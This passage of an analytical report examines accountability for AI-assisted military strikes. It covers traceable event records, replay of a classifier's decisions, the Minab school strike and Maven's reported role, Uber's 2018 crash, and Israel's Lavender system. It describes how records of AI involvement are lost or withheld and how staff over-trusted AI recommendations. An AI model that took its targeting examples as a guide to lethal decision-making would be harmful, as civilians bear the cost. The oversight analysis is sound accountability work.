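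The complaint about meaning has some merit. In the same speech, India asked for "proper tracing and record keeping" of weapons throughout their life cycle, to keep them away from terrorists. This adds another meaning, following the physical weapon from one owner to the next. A clause requiring "traceable" weapons could therefore refer to audited training data, a log of each strike, or serial numbers. But drafters could remove the ambiguity by defining the term, which is fairly easy for traceable events because they could list what an event record must contain.

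On September 3 the Chair kept the terms in a revised draft and added wording to clarify them, according to that day's UN transcript. The group adopted its final report the next day with all four terms removed. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) names Russia and the United States among the states that weakened the text, but does not identify who insisted on this deletion.

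Presenting the report the following week, the Chair said that its measures for reducing risk rest on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects, according to a UN transcript. This requirement is close to the British principle of "understanding", and it also leaves out records. In the UN session before the adoption, Turkey stated for the record that it did not read the report as requiring states to share source code or training data. Making events traceable would not require such sharing either, because a state can keep its records for its own investigators.

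UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists no text from the group later than this final report, so the group's latest text lacks the four terms, though others may follow. In November, states agreed to seek an international agreement on autonomous weapons, though The New Indian Express reported that the United States and Russia were among those reluctant. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), experts have two years to draft rules, and governments have not decided whether these will be binding. By September, Human Rights Watch had counted 76 states in favour of negotiating binding rules, including a majority of the convention's parties. Decisions under the convention require consensus, so that majority cannot restore the terms by itself.

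### The death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

On the night of February 2, 2024, the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a deadly drone attack on an American base in Jordan. One strike in Iraq hit a parked car and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who, according to his family, was standing a few metres away. *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (Airwars, 2026) describes an investigation of the case by Airwars, which monitors civilian harm, and the newspaper The Independent.

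That February, Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, had said that machine learning from Project Maven helped identify the targets. The military later accepted that it had killed one civilian in the strikes. It also sent al-Rawi's family a condolence letter, which did not mention the circumstances of the strike.

When the journalists asked whether AI had caused the error, a command spokesperson first said an internal investigation had found "no indication" of AI anywhere in the targeting process. The spokesperson then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of those Moore had described.

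Airwars sees an apparent contradiction between these replies, but both could be accurate if the investigators looked for signs of AI in files that would not have contained any. In that case, "no indication" would be very weak evidence that the strike did not involve AI. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of American assessments of civilian harm and reports that they have not examined the technology used to choose the target. Alternatively, the records may exist and the spokesperson may have been unable to see or discuss them.

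If the second reply is accurate, the command lacked traceable events, but it did not clearly breach the American principle. Even if Maven's engineers had documented every data source and design choice, the spokesperson could not have answered. With an event record, one search would answer the question. The target's file would list by number any detections that had contributed to it. If there were none, staff would have to enter "none", because a blank could also mean that nobody had kept track.

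Even a "yes" would not show that AI caused the death. If Maven picked out the car and the car was the intended target, the model would have been right, and any failure would lie in the check for people nearby. If Maven instead mistook an ordinary car for a military one, the model would have contributed directly to the death. Airwars reports that Maven's accuracy can fall below 30% in desert terrain like that of western Iraq. This is a reason to check for such a mistake, but it is not evidence that one happened here. For now, calling al-Rawi the first civilian whom a military has acknowledged killing in an AI-assisted strike depends on applying Moore's general statement to this target.

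The case also shows that records have to last for years. The letter of condolence is dated almost a year after the strike, and the journalists published their findings more than two years after it. A force that deleted its logs after 90 days would have had no logs left to check by either date.

### Labels on AI-made intelligence

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite pictures for the US military and adopted Maven, has begun to label some of its AI-generated intelligence products. According to Airwars, Vice Admiral Whitworth, then the agency's director, acknowledged that it used AI so routinely that it had created a standard disclosure for these products.

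A label like this could have helped answer the question about al-Rawi if it had stayed attached to the information until it reached the strike file. An analyst can easily leave the label behind when copying two sentences or a set of coordinates into a new document. Even if it survives, a label that only discloses the use of AI does not identify the model version or the picture, or show whether a person checked the result.

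The label will also become less informative as AI spreads and more products carry it. Whitworth wanted to use AI for "everything, not just targeting". Staff could not add the missing details by hand at the pace Whitworth has given for Maven, 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. The software would have to add a detection number to each label and copy that number into every later document that uses the detection. If the number were unclassified, someone without access to the intelligence could ask a cleared colleague to look up the right record.

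## What an investigator needs to reconstruct an incident

An investigator can use a detection number to find the right record, but what else they need depends on the question they have to answer. Suppose the object in the side street was an excavator clearing rubble, and the strike killed its driver. The force could hold three different inquiries.

| Inquiry | Questions about the excavator | Main evidence |
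|---|---|---|
| What happened | What did the camera record, what did the operator see, and whom did the strike kill? | Event record, wreckage, witnesses, satellite pictures |
| Who is responsible in law | What did the people who launched the munition and approved the strike know, and what should they have checked? | Orders, briefings, training records, interviews |
| How to prevent a repeat | Why did the classifier score an excavator as a tank, and why did nobody catch the mistake? | Replay, test results, training data, earlier wrong flags |

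The event record shows that the classifier scored the object 0.87 at 18:42:10 and that the operator approved the strike ten seconds later. The stored picture may show that the object was an excavator, but it probably won't show that someone was in the cab, so investigators also need to examine the wreckage and interview witnesses.

The law judges people on the information reasonably available to them at the time. If the reviewer's ban on towns was in force, a legal inquiry would start with who sent the munition there and whether the operator knew of the ban. The network's inner workings would matter little, because nobody in the chain of command knew them. They would matter more if the manufacturer had found the weakness and left it out of the file. Even if no individual committed a crime, the state may be responsible for a violation.

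Investigators trying to prevent a repeat need to know why the model erred only if the remedy is to change the model. Enforcing the ban on using the weapon in towns would prevent another strike like this one, whatever caused the model's error. But if the force wants a classifier that can recognise excavators, its engineers have to find out why the present one misidentified one.

These inquiries can interfere with each other. An operator who fears prosecution may not admit misreading the munition's mode, even though the people redesigning the screen need to know about the mistake. After an aircraft accident, the US Air Force runs a safety investigation, which keeps witness statements confidential, and a separate accident investigation, which it can publish. The same division would suit an AI-assisted strike, as long as both teams get the logs and the model, since only the statements need protection.

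### Standards for investigations

In 2019 the ICRC and the Geneva Academy, a research centre on the law of armed conflict, published the non-binding *Guidelines on Investigating Violations of International Humanitarian Law*. Their advice on recording operations and preserving evidence applies even before an incident. After an incident, someone should quickly assess whether a violation may have occurred. A criminal investigation is needed if there are reasonable grounds to suspect a war crime, while an administrative inquiry may be enough for lesser violations. Investigators should be independent, impartial, thorough and prompt, and as open as security allows.

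A prompt investigation of a strike that involved a trained model would include copying the model before the supplier's next update. An independent investigation could not be led by the engineers who built the model or the officials who approved it, though investigators would still need their help.

The American military often begins with a narrower inquiry, a civilian harm assessment. Under a Pentagon instruction of December 2023, the assessors decide whether it is "more likely than not" that an operation harmed civilians. They can find that it did without deciding whether anyone broke the law or why the mistake happened. When Airwars looked into al-Rawi's death, it found that these assessments have not examined the technology that helped choose the target.

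It is unclear how much of the 2023 procedure still works in 2026, after cuts to the staff who specialised in civilian harm. Its written standard of proof is of little use if nobody has time to collect the evidence. Wes Bryant, who used to assess civilian harm for the Pentagon, told ProPublica that there is now "zero accountability", but that is his judgement and doesn't show which steps the Pentagon has dropped.

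### Replay, step by step

Replay means running the stored model version again on the stored inputs, or on altered ones, to see what it does. For the excavator, it would have four steps:

1. **Restore the version.** Engineers load version 4.2, check its hash and set the threshold to 0.80. The software that crops and resizes the camera's picture has to match too.
2. **Rerun the inputs.** They feed in the picture that the classifier scored and check that the score is again 0.87. A different type of chip may change the last decimal places, which matters only for scores very close to the threshold.
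3. **Change one feature at a time.** They edit the picture, run it again and note how the score moves.
4. **Compare with the test results.** They look up whether the testers saw the same mistake, and how often.

The third step might produce these scores:

| Change to the picture | Score | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.87 | Yes |
| Boom painted out | 0.41 | No |
| A patch of wall of the same size painted out | 0.86 | Yes |
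| Mud replaced with dry tarmac | 0.84 | Yes |
| Scene brightened to midday | 0.82 | Yes |
| Dry tarmac and midday light together | 0.79 | No |

The painted-out wall is a control. Any edit to a picture can disturb a network, but painting out the wall changed the score by only 0.01, so the boom itself almost certainly caused the large drop. The last row shows a weakness of changing one feature at a time. The munition still flags the excavator if either the mud or the poor light remains, and the score falls below 0.80 only when both are removed. Someone who made only single changes could wrongly conclude that neither mattered. Engineers should therefore test some combinations. They should also photograph a real excavator with its boom up and down, since edited pictures can look odd.

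These scores are a local explanation of the flag, and the engineers got them without interpreting any of the network's weights. They don't show which other objects would cause the same mistake. To find that out, the engineers would have to test the network on objects such as cranes and harvesters, or study the network itself.

### What replay can show

Replay can help distinguish a defect from use outside the envelope or bad training data.

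If the stored picture scores only 0.35 in the laboratory, the munition that logged 0.87 may have had a damaged chip or corrupted software. The stored picture may also be the wrong one, so investigators should check the record before concluding that the munition was faulty.

If rerunning version 4.2 of the classifier on the same image gives a score of 0.87 again, the classifier behaved as it normally does with that image. The test report already lists tracked excavators and the town at dusk as known problems, so the inquiry should turn to why the force used the munition there.

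To look for bad data, engineers can search the training pictures for excavators. They might find 200 labelled "armoured vehicle", correct the labels, retrain the network and see the score fall to 0.20. Retraining starts from random weights, so the score will change a little even if nothing else does. The engineers should therefore retrain several times with the old labels too, to see how much of the fall could be chance. This traces the error to its source in the training data, as Sheh and Monteath want forensic explanations to do.

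A single strike gives almost no evidence of whether the error rate has changed. In the operator's example, the tests imply four wrong flags per sweep of the town at dusk, or 80 over 20 sweeps (142 at the upper 95% bound). If the logs contain 200, either the traffic was heavier than staff thought or the munition has become less accurate. The investigator can make this comparison only if the force kept records of the flags that crews rejected, and nobody had an obvious reason to save them.

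### Where replay fails

The original picture may no longer exist. If only the operator's compressed copy survives and it scores just under the threshold, an investigator who does not know about the compression could conclude that the munition malfunctioned or that the crew secretly lowered the threshold.

The model may also be gone, if the supplier has replaced it and nobody kept the old version. An investigator can run the new version to see whether it makes the same mistake, but that can't show why the old version made it.

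Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so they can give different outputs for the same input. The munition's classifier gives the same output each time, apart from tiny rounding differences. If the log includes the random numbers the system used, engineers may be able to reproduce a language model's output. Otherwise they have to run the model many times and report how often it makes the recommendation. If it never does so in 100 runs, the chance could still be up to 3% by the 3/n rule, so the original recommendation could have been a rare one.

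It is also hard to replay a whole flight. If the altered picture scores 0.41, the munition flies on instead of diving. No footage exists of the rest of that flight, so engineers have to simulate it, which adds uncertainty. Investigators can't rerun the operator's decision either. They can put other operators at the same screen, but those operators will probably guess why they are seeing this particular flag.

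### Uber's 2018 crash

This kind of inquiry has a good civilian precedent. On the night of March 18, 2018, a test car with Uber's automated driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's logs to establish how the system had classified her.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
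|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and unknown | Switching between not moving and driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Whenever the system changed its classification of the pedestrian, it ignored her earlier positions when predicting her path, so it kept losing the evidence that she was walking steadily across the road. It was also not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. When it recognised an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay to avoid sharp manoeuvres after false alarms.

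None of this explains why the system took a woman with a bicycle for a vehicle, but the NTSB could see what was wrong without knowing that. The system discarded an object's history every time its label changed, which is dangerous whatever causes the change.

A camera inside the car also recorded the operator looking down for most of the last six seconds, and phone records showed that a television programme was streaming on her phone. The NTSB found that she would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe if she had been paying attention. It also criticised Uber for reducing the crew from two people to one, rarely checking on its operators, and switching off the car's factory-fitted automatic braking without fully replacing it.

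Investigators compared Uber's data on the car's movements with separate records from Volvo, the car's manufacturer, and found them consistent. The road looked darker in one camera's recording than it did to investigators who visited at the same time of night, so the recording did not reliably show what the car's operator could have seen. A saved recording of a weapon operator's screen could similarly mislead a military investigator about what the operator could have seen.

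Uber then simulated the crash with newer software, from September 2018, and found that it would have recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. Volvo simulated its own braking system with 20 variations of how she might have walked. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 miles per hour in the other three. These results are useful, but both companies had an interest in the outcome, and Volvo's model assumed perfect sensors. Uber had also changed several things at once, so its simulation does not show which change would have prevented the crash.

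Uber's crash was easier to investigate than the strike on the excavator would be. The recorders survived, the company handed over its data, and the worst mistakes were in rules that engineers had written and could read. The munition only compares the classifier's score with a threshold to decide whether to raise the flag. Its log would therefore contain little besides the score, 0.87, and investigators would have to rely more on replay.

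The American system also kept the safety investigation separate from the criminal one. The NTSB investigates to prevent accidents, and US law bars its reports from use in lawsuits for damages. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber in 2019, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a US strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. A UN fact-finding mission reported that two cruise missiles killed 157 people, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media put the toll at 182.

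The Pentagon had not published its findings by late October. In July, Frankel (2026) wrote in *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* that the full story was still unknown. The reported causes therefore come from officials and other insiders who spoke to journalists, mostly anonymously. In March, a US official and another person familiar with the targeting confirmed to The Washington Post (2026) that the military had used outdated data.

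The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times report on how the warning got lost. The United States had listed the building as an Iranian naval facility. In 2019, years before the war, an analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool that wasn't linked to the official target database. Analysts reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the entry. The main database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input, and its replacement is years late.

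By 2026 the entry was badly out of date. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, citing CNN, reports that the Pentagon's target-development platform included alerts for users to re-verify old intelligence. Cohen's later CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, says that senior commanders bypassed such warnings. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war.

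Maven Smart System then recommended the site for attack on the first day, according to a September Bloomberg report summarised by EconoTimes. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes Maven as a decision-support program, and Bloomberg did not report that Maven ordered or carried out this strike. But people involved in the internal review told Bloomberg that some US Central Command staff had trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Maven had also cut the time spent working on proposed target lists from hours to minutes.

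Specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site before the strike. Bloomberg linked this to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role. The Decoder adds that target vetting, which checks the accuracy of the underlying intelligence, is optional under US doctrine, and that it was unclear whether anyone had asked for it.

It is hard to name a single cause of the strike because any of several people could have prevented it. The analyst's note would have been enough to stop it if the note had reached the database. A recent satellite picture would also have been enough, as would a commander who had acted on the alerts.

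### What the inquiries into Minab have covered

The military quickly completed the first two stages of its battle damage assessment and established within a week that the United States was responsible. CNN's sources said that a third stage, in which analysts review all the relevant imagery and intelligence, almost always follows a noteworthy strike but had not begun by early July. A US official replied that an independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage, because agencies involved in the strike should not investigate it.

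That argument has some merit, because the Defense Intelligence Agency usually carries out the third stage and also oversees the main target database. But an independent inquiry into fault doesn't have to delay the search for lessons. According to Cohen, Central Command restricted access to the interviews with people involved in the strike to a handful of officers, though other commanders still attacking Iran could have used the information in them. One source thought that both reviews could have gone ahead at the same time.

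Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using such old intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions, which is a legal violation whether or not anyone wanted to hit a school. The UN mission went further and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was the war crime of attacking a civilian object. Prosecuting individuals would require evidence of what they knew, so the most important records would be the alerts, with the names of the people who saw and dismissed them. An account of how Maven ranked the site would matter much less.

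### "Humans, not AI"

In March, human error seemed to have caused the strike on the Iranian school. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reported for Semafor that the compound was probably on a target list the US military had built over decades, and that human analysts had missed public information about the school and changes to the site. Satellite pictures showed new walls and a separate entrance. Officials told The New York Times that "human error in wartime" was a more likely cause than new technology.

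Bloomberg's September account agrees that people left a wrong entry in the database, but differs on how much AI had to do with what happened next. Albergotti's sources thought that AI was mostly for finding unknown or moving targets, so it would have had little to do with a fixed site on an old list. Bloomberg's sources said that Maven recommended this site and that some staff trusted the recommendation too much. If so, AI passed on an error people had made and made staff less likely to catch it.

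Bloomberg's account deserves somewhat more weight on this point because it came six months later and its sources had taken part in the internal review, while Semafor relied on former officers and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign. Neither group is disinterested, since people responsible for an AI programme have a reason to blame the database, whose managers in turn have a reason to blame the commanders who used it.

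Albergotti also argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since it can compare many satellite pictures or search the internet for a school. That may be true of a system whose users have set it up to do those things, but the system the military was using had the site on its list.

*Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) compares Minab with two earlier American strikes in Afghanistan. The first hit a medical facility in 2015 and killed at least 42 people. The second killed ten civilians in 2021, after the military misidentified its target. The 2015 strike predates Project Maven, so armed forces can make errors of this kind without AI. That supports holding the institution responsible, but investigators concerned with prevention still have to ask whether Maven made the error at Minab harder to catch.

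### What explaining Maven would have added

| Reported failure | Record that could confirm it | Would explaining a model help? |
|---|---|---|
| The database listed a school as a military site | The entry's history, with dates and sources | No |
| The 2019 note never reached the database | The note, and a list of who could read it | No |
| Commanders bypassed warnings about old data | Each alert, and who dismissed it | No |
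| Maven recommended the site | The recommendation and the data behind it | Perhaps |
| Staff trusted Maven too much | Time spent on each target, rejections, interviews | A little |
| Nobody reviewed the risk to civilians | Staffing decisions and the procedures in force | No |

Data provenance, meaning where each piece of information came from and how old it was, would have been more useful than a local explanation of Maven's recommendation. The explanation might have read "listed as a naval facility of the Revolutionary Guard", which would have accurately described why the software proposed the site and made the mistake more convincing. A provenance note such as "last confirmed from a picture taken seven years ago" gives a reader a reason to check again.

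But if CNN's sources are right, the commanders had warnings of this kind and went ahead, so showing provenance is not enough to prevent a repeat. Software could hold back a target until someone attached a recent picture or a named officer signed for an exception. The signature would also give a later investigator better evidence than an alert that disappears when clicked.

Rerunning the system could show whether the model needs closer study. Engineers would restore Maven and its databases as they were on February 28, confirm that the site appears on the list, change only the site's database entry from "naval facility" to "school", and run the system again. If the site disappears from the list, the old entry was decisive and little about the model remains to be explained. If it stays, something else led the system to list it, such as its position beside a military compound or a language model's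 faulty summary of a document. Investigators would then need to know how the model used that information. No published account reports whether anyone has run this test.

Reconstruction becomes harder with time. Klare reports that the Pentagon has barred Anthropic, whose Claude model was part of Maven during the attack, and brought in other AI companies to replace it. Maven has also changed. Unless someone preserved the February version and its data, engineers who rerun the list now will be testing a different system.

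### Changes to American targeting

The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg, reports that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir, which makes the software, made dozens of changes to Maven after the strike. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. The military has also added public information to the process and tightened the rules for reviewing planned targets before a strike.

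These changes address the old entry most directly. A system that compares the database with recent pictures and public listings might well have detected the school, since Albergotti notes that even Iranian business listings included it. But Maven can't correct the authoritative databases. If it flags a wrong entry and nobody updates the source, the error will remain for the next user, much as the analyst's note stayed in a separate tool in 2019.

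More flags also mean more work for analysts. Maven reportedly suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. If it had flagged one in ten, and each check took an analyst half an hour, the checks would have taken 50 hours. Seven analysts could finish them in about seven hours, but a commander in a hurry might decide not to wait. The reported changes include stricter reviews, but apparently nothing that stops a commander from overriding a warning. They also do not bring back the civilian-harm specialists.

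## Military secrecy and outside investigation of AI-assisted strikes

Investigators inside a force can restore an old software version or look up who dismissed an alert. Outsiders usually cannot, because nobody made the record, the force withholds it, or the force has released it in a form they cannot understand.

Suppose a journalist wants to know whether the munition mistook the excavator in the side street for a tank. A court order to release the munition's picture could settle the question in a day, but only if the munition stored one and the force has it. If the force releases only a line reading "0.87, v4.2, T 0.80", the journalist has part of the answer and needs an engineer to interpret it.

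Outside investigators may be unable to tell whether a record is missing or withheld, as in the case of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, where US Central Command had "no way of knowing" whether AI had helped select the target.

An institution can also avoid making a record it would not like. The standard third-stage intelligence review of the Minab strike had not begun by July, and one of Cohen's sources attributed this to "damage control". About a year earlier, a review of the same kind had contradicted President Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities. That review reached the press, and the director of the agency that wrote it later lost his job. The official explanation for the Minab case, that an independent inquiry was replacing the review, may also be true.

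Staff cuts have a similar effect. *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) describes an unreleased Pentagon report on the department's centre for protecting civilians. The centre went from 40 staff to nine during 2025 and scrapped a database of civilian harm records. Officials told Turse that the remaining staff may not investigate major incidents such as Minab. Without an investigation, there would be no analysis to release, even under a disclosure order.

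### What each outsider can demand

| Outsider | What they can demand | What usually stops them |
|---|---|---|
| Legislators | Documents and testimony, by subpoena if the majority agrees | Party loyalty, classification |
| Courts | Evidence, in cases they agree to hear | Rules that keep judges out of military decisions, state secrets |
| UN missions | Nothing, though they can interview witnesses and make legal findings | No access to military files |
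| Journalists | An answer to a records request, if necessary by suing | Delay, exemptions for classified material |
| Human rights groups | The same as journalists | The same, and access to the site |
| Families | Very little | Distance, cost, foreign courts |

Legislators have the most formal power, but in the United States the majority party holds most of it. In March 2026, 46 Democratic senators wrote to the Pentagon about Minab, and more than 120 House Democrats asked whether Maven had identified the school as a target, according to Military Times. Because they were in the minority, they could not compel an answer.

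This may soon change, because Democrats won control of Congress in November and have promised to investigate the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, according to CNA's *Hegseth vows to keep fighting from Pentagon, defends Iran war* (2026). They take control in January 2027. Associated Press' *The Latest* (2026) reports that the White House has already warned them against "blatant criminality" in their investigations. They will probably meet resistance to subpoenas, and court fights over subpoenas can last for years.

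On November 10, the outgoing House considered eight impeachment charges against Hegseth. One was that he had undercut measures to prevent civilian casualties, according to *Hegseth Survives Impeachment Attempt* (Sledge and Turse, 2026). The House voted 211 to 204 to send the charges to the Judiciary Committee, a move that *House Republicans sidestep effort to impeach Hegseth* (Kime, 2026) describes as quashing the effort. Impeachment is in any case a poor tool for finding out what happened, since its purpose is to remove an official.

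American courts have mostly refused to judge individual strikes. In 2010 a federal appeals court dismissed a suit by the owners of a Sudanese medicine factory that the United States had bombed in 1998, holding that such decisions belong to the elected branches. In 2017 the same court dismissed a suit by relatives of two men killed in a drone strike in Yemen for the same reason, though the relatives had no vote in American elections. Judge Janice Rogers Brown agreed with the result but wrote separately that congressional oversight was "a joke".

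Courts are more useful for enforcing requests for records, though they work slowly. *The Intercept Sues U.S. Military Over Iran Casualty Tally and Blacklist* (Valdez, 2026) reports that The Intercept, a news site, asked the Pentagon in August for records about American casualties in the Iran war and sued in November, having received none. A request for targeting records on a foreign school would probably be even harder to enforce, because more of them would be classified.

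Human rights groups often depend on the legislators. A dozen such groups urged Congress in November to examine civilian harm from American strikes in Yemen, according to *Humanitarian Orgs Demand Answers on Yemen War After Hegseth Impeachment Fails* (Turse, 2026). Victims' families have the least power, although they often have the best evidence of who died, where and when.

### The double black box

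Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia who has advised the White House on national security, named this problem in *The Double Black Box* (2025). National security agencies are already a black box to the public because they work in secret. When they adopt AI whose reasoning people cannot follow, they put a second black box inside the first.

Secrecy combined with an opaque AI model can be worse than the two problems separately. Someone inside knows the answer to an ordinary secret and can tell a judge or a committee in private, but when the model is opaque, even a fully cooperative official may not know why the system picked a target. Deeks worries that overseers can then no longer ensure that decisions are lawful and competent, that officials can give reasons for them, and that someone is held accountable for them.

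Deeks looks for remedies mainly inside the secret system. One is a law on high-risk national security AI, modelled on the American rules for covert action, which require the president to approve an operation in writing and inform the intelligence committees. Agencies would also need lawyers and inspectors who understand the technology. Deeks also expects some pressure from less formal checks, such as allies refusing to share intelligence with a system they distrust, or companies objecting to how agencies use their products.

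The covert action model is hard to scale. Presidents can approve covert operations one at a time, but Maven reportedly suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war. A president could realistically approve the system and its general uses, but not each target. Congress would then have learned nothing about the entry for the school, only that Maven existed and what it was for, which it already knew. The law would also have to require records of individual strikes. Even then, the records would matter only if committees chose to use them, and the Minab letters came from the minority party, which lacked the votes to act.

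The two boxes also probably do not matter equally. Lawfare's article on Minab attributes the problem to the Pentagon's flawed process for selecting targets, whether or not that process included AI. If engineers could explain every recommendation Maven made but the Pentagon released nothing, outsiders would know no more than they do now. They would understand most of what went wrong if the Pentagon released the database entry, the alerts and the names of those who dismissed them, even if Maven stayed opaque. For outsiders, the outer box is therefore the bigger obstacle. Deeks's point about the inner box applies mainly to people allowed to see the files.

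### The Minab report since April

The Pentagon said in March that a general from outside Central Command would investigate the strike.

| Date in 2026 | What happened to the report |
|---|---|
| April | The investigating officer submits it to Central Command |
| May | The head of Central Command tells Congress that the investigation is "complex" |
| June 19 | A news report describes the investigation as in its final stages |
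| July 13 | More than two dozen senators demand the findings within a week |
| October 15 | Bloomberg reports that the Pentagon will hold the report until after the elections |
| October 20 | Hegseth says that the investigation is still under way |
| November 3 | Midterm elections |

Lawmakers and an official who spoke to CNN gave the April date. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that the senators wanted an unclassified version of the findings and a plan to prevent another such strike. The Pentagon replied that the investigation was "ongoing", although KABC's *Pentagon Nears Completion of Investigation Into Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) had reported more than three weeks earlier that it was nearly finished.

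Some of the delay has a reasonable explanation. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, told Congress that the school stood on an active cruise missile base. The official who spoke to CNN said the failures went back years and involved several layers, so the command had to look further. Commanders also commonly send such reports back with questions. These reasons could justify a few more months of work, but they hardly justify the lack of any interim account. President Trump has meanwhile doubted that there can be a "conclusive report" at all.

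The October report is harder to reconcile with those reasons. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) says Bloomberg reported that the Minab report had been nearly finished for months, and that Hegseth's advisers told staff it would not be released before November 3. If so, the date depended on an election, which has no bearing on protecting intelligence sources. Five days later, a reporter asked Hegseth what he had to say to the families. In a clip posted by Rupar (2026), he answered that the Pentagon would release the report "when it's time".

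The report had still not appeared publicly by early December, more than nine months after the strike. By contrast, Central Command published a redacted investigation just under seven months after American aircraft destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015. It described how the crew, whose coordinates had led to an open field, then picked a large building nearby that roughly matched the description of their target. The Pentagon can therefore publicly explain a chain of targeting mistakes when it chooses to.

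### What outsiders established about Minab

Outsiders have established a good deal without the report. Using satellite pictures, Amnesty International found that a wall separating the school from the Revolutionary Guard compound had appeared between 2013 and 2016. The Washington Post and outside experts dated the separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016 and found a play area in Google Earth imagery from 2017. Reuters found that the school had its own website. Footage from the day showed a Tomahawk, a cruise missile that Iran does not have, which undermined Trump's first claim that Iran was responsible.

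The death toll is fairly firm, since the local prosecutor counted 156 deaths and the UN mission counted 157. Crust News reports that the prosecutor's list has 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. This breakdown deserves more trust than Iranian state media's total of 182 because others can check each part.

The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. It considered the school "clearly identifiable" and wrote that the failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence". The US State Department replied that it did not consider the report credible.

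The public evidence supports some parts of this finding better than others. Anyone with the satellite pictures can check that the school was identifiable. Ten years of visible changes are also strong evidence that the institution as a whole was careless, but they can't show what one officer had on the screen that morning.

Outsiders could establish least about the role of AI. A crater looks the same whether a program or a person proposed the target, and witnesses cannot know which did. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that the official investigators were examining whether AI models or other data programs were to blame. Since then, everything specific about Maven's part has come from insiders, who disagree. Albergotti's sources blamed people, while Bloomberg's later said that Maven had recommended the site. EconoTimes reports that even David Petraeus, a retired general who once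 ran Central Command, could say in October only that he believed a human had made the final decision.

Leaks are therefore the main evidence on the question lawmakers asked in March. They have been valuable, but sources choose what to leak, and an outsider can't check whether a source saw the whole file or only one page.

### The New York Times archive

In December 2021 The New York Times published more than 1,300 military assessments of reported civilian casualties from the air war against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. The reporter Azmat Khan had begun requesting them in 2017, and the newspaper had to sue before the Pentagon released them. The military had written at least 2,800 assessments in the period the files cover, so the published set held fewer than half.

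Khan used the files to compare the military's conclusions with evidence on the ground at about 100 strike sites. The military attributed only 4% of the cases it accepted as credible to mistaking civilians for fighters. Khan found this mistake in 17% of the incidents examined on the ground, and those incidents accounted for nearly a third of the deaths and injuries. The gap is large, but the two percentages are not strictly comparable because the sites were not a random sample.

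The military's investigators had visited the site in only one of the archive's 1,300 assessments, and had interviewed survivors or witnesses in only two. None of the files recorded a finding of wrongdoing. A lawsuit can force an agency to hand over records it holds, but it can't fill these gaps, because American public records law doesn't require agencies to create records.

That limit would matter more today, because recent assessments have not covered AI. A journalist who won the release of all of them would probably learn little about it. The archive's main lesson for AI-assisted strikes is that someone has to add a question about AI to the assessment form years before anyone sues for the records.

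### Israel's answers about Lavender and the Gospel

Israel's public statements are an example of disclosure that outsiders can't interpret. In November 2023, its military used its website to describe the Gospel as a system that rapidly produces recommendations for analysts, who then make their own identification. The military presented this speed as an achievement.

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine, citing six unnamed intelligence officers, that the Israeli military's Lavender system had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The officers said the system was wrong in about 10% of cases, and that they sometimes spent 20 seconds on a target. The military replied that it used no AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It called the software "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts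 had to verify each target independently.

Both descriptions could fit the same software, because a program that combines phone records, addresses and contacts to give each person a score could be called either a database or a prediction tool. In a talk in February 2023, a senior officer in Israeli signals intelligence described software that starts from known militants and finds others who resemble them, which sounds more like prediction. But it is not certain that this software was Lavender.

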